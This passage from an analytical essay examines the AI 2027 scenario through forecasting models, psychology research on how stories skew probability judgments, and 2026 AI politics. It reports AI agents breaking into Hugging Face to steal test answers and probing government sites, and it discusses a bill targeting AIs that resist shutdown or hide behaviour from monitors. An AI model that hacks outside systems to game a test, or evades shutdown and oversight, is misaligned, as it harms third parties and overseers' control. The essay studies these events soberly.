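or 9.5 percent. The news of a leak would then more than double her estimate. Now suppose that she considers a different question, whether AI will top a national poll of public worries. She again says 30 percent, but she expects a slowdown 11 percent of the time if it does and 9 percent if it doesn't. The answer would hardly move her. A poll may make a livelier chapter, but on her numbers the leak deserves the branch point. These values are again only illustrations, and another forecaster might reverse them.

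A tree can also be scored in parts. Nobody can check the chance of a good outcome from a committee vote until there is a committee, but the early questions resolve within months, and a forecaster who does badly on those deserves less trust on the rest. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research.

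### A chance of intervention that rises with incidents

A tree still puts each decision at a fixed point, but governments can act before or after an October meeting. Another approach is to give every year some chance that a government steps in, and to let that chance grow as things go wrong. The AI 2027 models leave out government intervention, so this rate would have to come from outside them.

Take a chance of 5 percent in a year with no serious AI incident behind it, and let each incident add 10 percentage points to every later year. With one incident a year, the yearly chances are 5, 15, 25 and 35 percent. The chance that no government has stepped in after four years is

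0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.39,

so the chance that one has is about 61 percent. Without incidents it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The inputs are guesses, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Speed changes the result more than anything else. If all four stages pass in nine months, as they might in AI 2027's takeoff, each lasts about ten weeks. With the same incidents and yearly rates, the chance of intervention drops from 61 percent to about 16 percent, because there is less time for anyone to intervene. Legislatures and ministries would still need time to turn panic into a rule, even if four scandals in nine months caused more panic than four scandals in four years.

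A disagreement about takeoff speed is therefore partly a disagreement about politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is less than one year, 50 percent that it is less than four and 75 percent that it is less than ten. At the illustrative rates with yearly incidents, a government has a 5 percent chance of acting within a one-year gap and a 61 percent chance within a four-year one. AI 2027's short takeoff makes political rescue look unlikely even without any assumptions about the character of politicians.

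The model assumes that incidents make intervention more likely, and there is some evidence for that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test, people inside and outside the AI companies became alarmed. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted the government to step in, since no company can credibly slow down alone. But the government may not do so, and Harms's expectation about warning signs conflicts with the model's assumption. If people get used to incidents, each one could raise the chance of intervention by less than the last, or even lower it.

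People may also react before any incident. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict. He criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence for including feedback that makes the danger worse while leaving out feedback that would hold it back, and he expects more forks than these scenarios allow. In the model, this would mean a starting rate above 5 percent that climbs as people come to believe the forecasts.

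Later events can help settle some of this. Suppose four years pass with an incident in each and no government acts. The chance of that was 39 percent under the rising rate and 81 percent under a flat 5 percent rate, so the evidence would favour the flat rate by about 2 to 1. A forecaster who started out giving the two rates equal odds should then be about two-thirds confident that incidents make no difference.

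## How readers interpret the two endings

Most people read AI 2027 as a story, with one or both of its endings, and few check its numbers. They come away with an impression of how likely the events are and what someone should do about them. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s on how stories change people's sense of what is likely, and the results suggest several ways in which two vivid endings could mislead readers. No published experiment appears to have tested readers of AI 2027, so what is known about them comes from interviews, essays and posts.

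### When a longer story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely, but people often think it does. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found it among professional forecasters judging a political story (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The second group therefore gave the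 two events together more than three times the probability that the first group gave the suspension alone.

The effect seems larger when people would not have thought of the added event themselves. The forecasters gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance, and a 0.36 percent chance when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this gap was smaller because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

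Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another test, 171 students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Half of them read that he had killed an employee, and 23 percent of this group ranked that as more likely than his being a drug addict. The other half read that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50 percent ranked that above drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind at once.

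The leaked memo in AI 2027 arguably meets all three conditions. It explains why a government would step in, leaks are common, and someone wondering whether the US government will restrain an AI company may not think first of a whistleblower. If the result carries over, people who have just read how the memo gets from the company to the newspaper and the committee will rate that whole sequence as more likely than other people rate a slowdown of any kind. The race ending should also seem more likely to its readers, since few people asked about human extinction would think of a peace treaty negotiated by AIs.

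People make the error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, and 65 percent gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers first asked other students what share of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 percent. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25 percent. A reader who pictures 100 futures and asks how many contain a slowdown of any kind should therefore be less likely to make the error than one who asks whether the story seems plausible.

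Other psychologists have argued that the fallacy is partly a misunderstanding, because "probable" in everyday speech can mean something close to "plausible". This objection is weaker for the Istanbul result, because the forecasters picked percentages from a scale. But their estimates were tiny, and none of them compared the two statements directly, so the threefold gap is a poor guide to how large an error a reader of AI 2027 would make.

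Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They compare a political analyst who adds plausible causes to a lawyer who fills the gaps in a case with guesses about motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and so more convincing, although each one can only lower the chance that the whole account is true. The contract behind AI 2027's committee is a guess of this kind.

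### Futures that neither ending shows

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. The full version had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with three branches removed. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. Non-mechanics made a larger error.

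The same error could make AI 2027's endings look much more likely than they are. In an invented example, a reader with a full list of possible futures gives the two endings a 40% chance, four other named futures 50%, and everything else 10%. If the list omits the four named futures, the reader should raise "everything else" to 60%. A reader who makes the mechanics' error raises it only to 35%, which leaves 65% for the two endings.

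The names of the endings probably make this worse. A committee asked whether to slow down can vote yes or no, so "race" and "slowdown" sound as if they cover every possibility. Apart from a tie, they do cover the outcomes of the vote. But each ending also includes a treaty, a successor AI and several years of politics, and the world could slow down or race in many other ways. AI 2027 gives readers a button for each ending, with no equivalent of the mechanics' branch for "all other problems".

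Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people forget branches missing from a fault tree: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). Trust could matter a great deal for AI 2027, because a reader who learns that its experienced forecasters explored many branches and published two might reasonably infer that those two are the most likely. That inference is fair for the race ending but not for the slowdown ending, which the authors wrote to show humans staying in control.

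### Imagining one ending, or both

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well as picture it made no difference.

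By analogy, someone who reads only the race ending should think an AI takeover is more likely than someone who reads only the slowdown ending does. Many visitors may well read only one, since the site asks them to pick. The football result suggests that the effect could be uneven. Reading an ending might change someone's belief in a dramatic outcome such as extinction, but not their estimate of something less dramatic, such as how many months a committee could delay a project.

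Stories that are hard to imagine can have the opposite effect. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had students picture themselves catching an invented illness. Students who pictured concrete, familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. The slowdown ending includes two AIs bargaining over the resources of space and a bloodless coup that superintelligences had planned for years. A reader who can't picture these events may come to think a slowdown is less likely, even though a slowdown would require neither of them.

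Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, asked experts to work through many scenarios for how Canada might break up, and ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which the economist Bryan Caplan summarises in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. Scaling those answers back to a total of 100 percent would lower a 30 percent estimate to about 19 percent.

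The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts gave higher probabilities to events that never happened. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. Here the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, because they took each new possibility seriously, while the hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. If that holds for AI, well-informed, open-minded readers are the most likely to make this mistake. Such a reader might finish AI 2027 giving humans a 60 percent chance of losing control and a 60 percent chance of keeping it.

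Tetlock's experts did much more than read two endings, so the effect on an ordinary reader is probably smaller. Training may also correct the error. In a later forecasting tournament, researchers taught some participants to build scenarios and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

The mechanics had 100 cases to divide, so their total stayed right, but they assigned too few cases to the missing branches. Tetlock's experts instead gave probabilities that added up to too much. A reader who compares AI 2027's endings with each other is more likely to underestimate the outcomes it leaves out, as the mechanics did, while one who considers each ending separately is more likely to give the endings too high a combined probability, as the experts did.

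Because the two endings of AI 2027 differ so much in outcome, readers can come to treat what they have in common as settled. In both endings, a superintelligence exists by April 2028, and AIs negotiate a treaty between the United States and China. Readers can argue about which ending is likelier without questioning either of these events. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, questioned another shared assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves.

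### Experiments with stories about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, is more relevant. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or described AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms. This suggests that stories about AI takeover can raise concern without displacing other concerns. But a headline takes seconds to read and doesn't branch into two endings. People can also become more worried about an outcome without thinking any particular path to it more likely.

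*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a method similar to how AI 2027's second ending came about. A language model wrote short stories about harm from AI in the media, then rewrote them as if a law required transparency about AI-generated content. In a study, 234 participants rated the stories on qualities such as severity and plausibility. They saw the law as effective against harms to work and well-being, but mostly ineffective against harms to security and social cohesion.

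Ratings like these measure how effective a policy seems in a story, where the writer decides whether it works. AI 2027's slowdown ending has the same limitation. It shows how the authors think a committee vote might save the world, but a reader who concludes that one would has seen no test of that.

A direct experiment on AI 2027 would be simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the story up to the vote and then the race ending, the slowdown ending, both or neither. They could ask half of each group to divide 100 futures between the two endings and everything else, and the other half to judge each outcome separately. If individual answers varied with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the usual rule of thumb (16 times the square of the standard deviation divided by the difference) gives

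16 × (25 ÷ 10)² = 100

people per group to detect a difference of 10 points reliably. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 400 per group. The groups here are those the researchers want to compare, so splitting each by type of question would double the numbers. A follow-up a month later would show whether any change lasted longer than the mood of the ending.

### Forecast, fiction or advertisement

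People who discuss AI 2027 in public are not typical of its readers, so their reactions show the range of interpretations but not how common each one is. In a recommendation on its front page, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls it a scenario-type prediction and says that nobody has a crystal ball, but that such work can help people notice important questions. Joshua Rothman, in the *New Yorker*'s *Two Paths for A.I.* (2025), compared it to a science fiction story with charts. Kokotajlo told him that it was definitely a prediction.

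Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, treats AI 2027 as a failed forecast. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, written after Kokotajlo acknowledged that his own expectations had moved later, describes it as the scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 "and in short order kills us all". According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry because he felt misled.

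Marcus's one-line summary describes only the race ending, leaving out the fork, the committee and the ending in which people survive. The word "postponed" also implies that the authors' most likely year was a fixed date. Krishnan's anger, as Marcus reports it, suggests that at least one important reader had not noticed that the authors' median dates were later. The scenario mentions this in its first footnote, but it should have been more prominent.

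Marcus had also criticised the scenario when it came out, writing that there was "some very small probability" of the future going exactly as described and a vastly higher one of it going differently. He is right, and the authors would agree, but the same is true of any equally detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls. His argument works against readers who treat AI 2027 as a timetable, but it doesn't show that the story's general direction is wrong. Marcus makes that case separately, by claiming that the reasoning behind its prediction of enormous change is thin.

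He also calls such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that these companies raise huge sums by persuading investors that AGI is imminent. He thinks when an outside group with a talent for science fiction tells the same story, it distracts people from the weaknesses in the companies' case and gives more power to those racing hardest. Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipate the charge in their footnotes, where they write that dismissing the prospect of superintelligence as hype would be "a grave mistake" and that they have no desire to hype AI.

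That reply addresses their motives, but Marcus mostly complains about effects. An investor could take the first part of the scenario seriously and ignore the rest, even though a story in which the leading company's product kills almost everyone is an unlikely way to attract investment. Before the vote, the scenario describes a company whose AI becomes more valuable every month, and the warning comes mostly in the endings. The claim that it works as marketing is therefore most plausible for readers who stop at or before the fork. Marcus offers no evidence about how many investors read the scenario or changed their minds because of it.

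He also objects that the scenario is a work of fiction and not of science. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in another footnote that the last decade is full of things that sounded like science fiction and then happened, and that the AIs of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012. This is a good answer to someone who rejects the story only because it sounds strange, but it doesn't help anyone tell which strange stories will come true. It also doesn't help with the vote, which is one of the least strange events in the scenario, since committees often split 6–4.

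Readers who treat AI 2027 as fiction judge its two endings as they would a film's alternative endings, preferring one for its mood or moral without asking which is likelier. They avoid most of the errors in the experiments because they don't estimate likelihood at all, but they also miss the claim that the scenario's authors most wanted people to dispute.

### Who is supposed to choose

At the end of October 2027 in the story, the website displays "Choose Your Ending" above two buttons, one for each continuation. This is a convenient way to arrange a long web page, and it also asks the reader to make the decision that a committee of ten makes in the story. Unlike them, the reader can go back and try the other option.

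The buttons encourage readers to see the fork as a choice put to the public, in which both endings are available and the difference between them is a matter of will. The buttons don't show that the authors found the race ending more plausible, or that the slowdown ending needs a good deal of luck after the vote. Readers who click "slowdown" may also feel that they have chosen the authors' preferred policy.

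Kokotajlo and colleagues try to prevent that last impression. In a disclaimer before the slowdown ending, they write that they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch. They are happy about some of the choices in the slowdown ending but don't think anyone should aim to be in such a desperate position. They also express support for people who argue for different choices, including those who want to stop building ever more powerful AI. A reader who clicks on "race" and then closes the page may never see the disclaimer.

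The researcher Saffron Huang complained on X in April 2025 that AI 2027 makes frightening outcomes look unavoidable and buries the points at which people could act. The fork, where readers click a button to choose an ending, is the most visible such point, but it comes after two years of events with no alternatives. Readers can't choose whether China steals OpenBrain's model, whether Congress regulates AI in 2026, or whether OpenBrain automates its own research. Those decisions may matter more to someone who wants to change the outcome than the vote at the fork, in which they will have no say.

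Vice President JD Vance is the scenario's best-known reader and is nearly a character in it. He said he had read it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

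His answer closely follows the case against slowing down that executives make to the Oversight Committee. It shows that a reader can reach the fork, recognise the dilemma and still find the executives more persuasive. The authors wanted the vote to be believable, so they gave the executives a serious argument. He may not have got that argument from AI 2027, since people in Washington had worried about a race with China for years, and he didn't say that the scenario recommends a race.

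Readers looking for advice to race China can find it in the slowdown ending, where the President concentrates American computing power in one company, turns down a compromise and wins. The apparent lesson is that America should build a large lead and give up a little of it for safety. The race ending contradicts that lesson, because America keeps its lead and almost everyone dies. Even in the slowdown ending, the President's gamble succeeds only through luck.

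Summaries can also easily distort the fork by saying that AI 2027 gives odds at each branch point. It doesn't, but readers could easily assume that the vote, the most important event in the story, has a probability attached, because the numbers around it are so precise. The footnotes specify 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials with access to the secret project, break both groups down by team or agency, and put the rise in unemployment over the previous year at 1 percent.

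A summary that says OpenBrain's leaders make the decision is closer to the truth. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that when they call some later evidence against Agent-4 sufficient, they mean sufficient for those leaders, and that most people would have needed far less. But such a summary is still misleading because government officials also vote, which makes the story partly about whether a government can restrain a company, and not only about whether a company can restrain itself. The same team blurred this distinction in AI 2040, whose company-led Plan C continues into the slowdown ending.

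A footnote to the race ending compares the two endings using *The Abolition of Man*, in which C. S. Lewis describes "Conditioners", a small group with the power to shape all future generations as it likes. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts have this role in the race ending, and that the Oversight Committee has it in the slowdown ending. This complicates what may be the most natural reading, that one ending is good and the other bad. A visitor who chose the slowdown ending and read nothing else would not see this comparison.

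## The political reactions of 2026 compared with the story

Three of AI 2027's political predictions were for 2026. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in the middle of the year. Late in the year, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and the Department of Defense starts contracting directly with OpenBrain. The real 2026 had far more political activity over AI, much of it from people who do little in the story.

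### The predictions already due

In the story, China's leader has the country's AI companies start sharing information immediately. Almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. All the best researchers join the collective over the following year.

Chinese companies still looked like ordinary competitors in the summer of 2026. MINT Research, a newsletter, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew AI companion features in July because of new government rules. MiniMax still earned more from character chats than from anything else, and a DeepSeek researcher was recruiting users to test role-play. That month ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined how Beijing might react to much stronger models. Its scenarios included stricter licensing and a speech hinting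 that companies should share their breakthroughs, both well short of nationalisation. Some secret sharing may have begun, but a single site taking four-fifths of new chips would be hard to hide. The story was right that Chinese developers would be short of chips, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes them adapting to the shortage. But the shortage already existed when AI 2027 came out, so the prediction deserves little credit.

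The protests were smaller and more scattered than predicted. The largest count, of up to 500 people, is a twentieth of the crowd in the story. More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Organisers of what appears to be the same march claimed up to 500, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported, and another 200 people protested against data centres at Virginia's state capitol. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that dozens marched to City Hall in September and asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. Students walked out of colleges in October in a nationwide protest, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), and hundreds marched in London again in November.

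Conservative activists from a group whose name translates as "Humans First" also toured the country by bus that autumn, covering more than 8,000 miles and 35 stops in five weeks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan described the tour in an October 2026 article, in Arabic, on the clash between Trump's base and the technology companies. The group wants communities to have a say over data centres, which it blames for rising electricity prices and the loss of rural land, whereas the protesters in AI 2027 fear for their jobs. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Al Bayan adds that local resistance from both parties threatens to slow construction. Such resistance could slow AI without a committee or evidence of misalignment, but AI 2027 leaves it out. It would limit only computing power, though, and in the story better algorithms drive progress in the final months.

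The military contracts came early and with a public fight. In the story, the Pentagon's deal with OpenBrain is public, but the company doesn't draw attention to it. In reality, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic at the end of February after the company refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI announced its own deal almost at once, as KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) reported. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to seek to end contracts with AI companies whose conduct doesn't fit the memorandum's policies. One law firm takes this to cover companies that restrict what the government may do with their models, according to MINT Research. The memorandum also included a waiver letting the National Security Agency use Anthropic's Mythos model.

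AI 2027 therefore got the direction of the political reaction right but missed the conflict that arose. In the story, officials worry that OpenBrain's aims may differ from America's, whereas in 2026 a company lost its contract after objecting to the government's aims. A real committee of officials and executives might disagree about what the military may do with an AI as easily as about whether to slow it down.

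### What the authors graded

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating in February that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent. The best score on one coding test reached 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 percent, while the median single prediction was at 84 percent.

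The 65 percent grade covers technology and business, with measures that include test scores, computing power, revenue and the speed of AI research. There is no equivalent grade for the political judgement in AI 2027, because the story's chapters on 2025 barely mention the government, apart from OpenBrain assuring it that a new model will refuse malicious requests.

The pace of progress still affects who would be in office. The October 2027 vote comes 30 months after AI 2027's publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace, the same technical stage would arrive after 40 months, in August 2028, during a presidential campaign. At 65 percent, it would arrive after 46 months, in February 2029, a month after the next inauguration. The officials on the committee could then belong to a different administration.

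Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their view sharply in November 2026. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this the team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent.

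The February grade covers what AI had achieved by the end of 2025, while the November estimate concerns how much AI now speeds up further research. The estimate relies on a rough figure for one company. All the team's forecasters now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI that could replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers that less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting. If the team is right, the story's date for the vote is realistic again, and the current administration would have to deal with it.

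### How people learned of the danger

In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo. In July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI published its account on 21 July. In the story, OpenBrain can sideline or fire employees who might talk, but a company cannot do this to outsiders whose computers its AI has attacked.

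Outside evaluators have become another source of information. METR's estimate in November came from work inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators too. If embedded evaluators are free to publish bad news, they could make a leak like the one in the story unnecessary.

The evidence also differed. In the story, OpenBrain's researchers have only indirect signs of what Agent-4 may be planning. In July there was an actual break-in, but people could still disagree about what it meant. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and MINT Research reports that the security expert Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". If he is right, the incident showed more about the company's precautions than about the models' goals. Executives could make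 the same argument to a committee after a much worse incident.

OpenAI deactivated the more capable of the two models and restricted researchers' access to it. This resembles what the worried researchers in the story want for Agent-4, but OpenAI gave up much less than OpenBrain would. OpenAI said its model was a prototype it had never intended to release, whereas OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for most of its research.

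### The companies ask for limits

In AI 2027 the worried researchers are a faction inside one company, and its leaders mostly resist them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed the message (Choussat and Khoja, 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*).

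In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals lobby in July 2027 for rules to slow it down because they can no longer compete, but the President already sides with OpenBrain. In reality, the leading companies asked in 2026 for limits that would also apply to themselves. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was describing a general appeal from AI executives and researchers to governments and rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Of the differences from the story, this is the hardest to reconcile with its October vote, in which OpenBrain's chief executive opposes slowing down.

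The July statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone else did too. A company can sincerely want that arrangement and still race until it exists.

The companies' pauses were short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to some of its training in August. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had released a new flagship model, Astra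 6.2, by late November. Each company decided for itself when to pause and resume. In the story, OpenBrain replaces its best model with a much weaker one. The 2026 pauses were closer to the compromise proposed by OpenBrain's chief executive, which is to add safeguards and resume.

In an essay around the beginning of December, Amodei set out five things that AI legislation should include. OpenAI proposed tracking how well its basic models predict text, as one measure that could help companies pace their progress. AI 2027 includes no such proposals before the vote, and its committee has to decide without an agreed measure of when progress is too fast.

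### What Washington did

The first government restrictions came before the July incident and relied on an existing law. The Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It then had OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan says the process had few rules and little transparency. In the story, the government tightens OpenBrain's security before the vote but doesn't block a release.

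Controls on releases would not have addressed the danger in October 2027, because Agent-4 is dangerous while it works inside OpenBrain. The committee votes on that internal use. A government could restrict every product that OpenBrain sells without slowing Agent-4's research. The restrictions might even speed up the research, because chips that no longer serve customers can run experiments.

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, comes closer to the story's decision. According to MINT Research's summary, it would let the Department of Homeland Security act if a powerful AI interfered with a lawful shutdown order, hid its behaviour to evade monitoring, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The department could limit the system's computing power, shut it down, or make the company return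 to an earlier version, which is close to what OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. An appeal would not suspend the order, and disobeying could cost $20 million a day. That is a little over a third of OpenAI's daily revenue in late 2025, so a company that thought it was months from superintelligence might decide to pay.

The Act would also give the power to restrain a company to a government department, not to a committee that includes the company's own leaders. Critics fear that a politicised department could use this power against companies it dislikes. Others doubt that the department is ready, since the agency that would write the rules had no confirmed director. The Act might not have covered the July incident, because it excludes structured tests. The rival FRONTIER Act would put oversight in the Department of Commerce instead.

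In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas but passes no limits on AI. In 2026, too, investigations came more easily than laws. Senator Josh Hawley began one into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress late in the year. In late November, Mowshowitz was still listing senators' calls for action on AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's low expectations of Congress have held up so far. They gave less attention to regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, plays no part in the events leading to the story's vote, but Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that it was investigating the industry.

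President Trump opposed binding limits. He thought a strong, smart president was the only protection AI needed, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is stronger, because officials sit on it and it can stop a model. Still, *AI 2027* captured something of the President's attitude. His advisers in the story warn that nationalising OpenBrain would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and Al Bayan, citing CNN, reports that Trump has repeatedly used much the same image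 for AI and data centres.

Diplomacy with China also progressed earlier than in the story, where Chinese approaches in August 2027 produce no agreement and a treaty comes only in July 2028. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel does not limit anyone's research, and many people still object that America could not tell whether China was keeping to a slowdown. In Patel's November discussion, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how soon superintelligence will come, but both thought America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

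### Whether 2026 makes a slowdown more likely

AI 2027 predicted faster technological progress in 2025 than occurred, according to its authors' grading, but by the summer of 2026 politics was well ahead of the story. In AI 2027, the political backlash comes only in the autumn of 2027, after Agent-4. In reality, weaker systems had led to bills, investigations and a mass appeal from AI workers more than a year earlier.

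The reactions of 2026 could leave a future committee with a draft law to work from, outside evaluators it trusts and a contact in Beijing, none of which OpenBrain's committee has in AI 2027. But officials may also learn that an incident can end with a voluntary accord and a new model two months later. Harms expected people in power to get used to warning signs, and one summer of alarm is too little evidence to tell whether he is right.

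The events of 2026 can't show how the committee in AI 2027 would vote, because nobody that year had to choose with an AI like Agent-4 already at work and a rival close behind. An executive who votes to shut down Agent-4 may give up the lead, and signing a statement about future tools requires very little sacrifice by comparison. The events do show that AI 2027 gives workers, executives, regulators and local opponents of data centres too small a part before the vote, and that it leaves out the possibility that a company would refuse the government.

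### Can a forecast change what it predicts?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of its failure and withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning of traffic jams persuades enough drivers to stay at home. AI 2027 could defeat itself if its race ending frightens officials into slowing AI down, or fulfil itself if its portrayal of China frightens them into speeding AI up.

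A forecaster can allow for this in principle. Suppose that the chance of a race is 80 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 points of published probability alarm officials enough to lower the real chance by 5 points. A published forecast of 80 percent would then bring the real chance down to 40 percent and prove far too high. The forecast that stays correct after publication is the q for which

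q = 0.8 − 0.5q,

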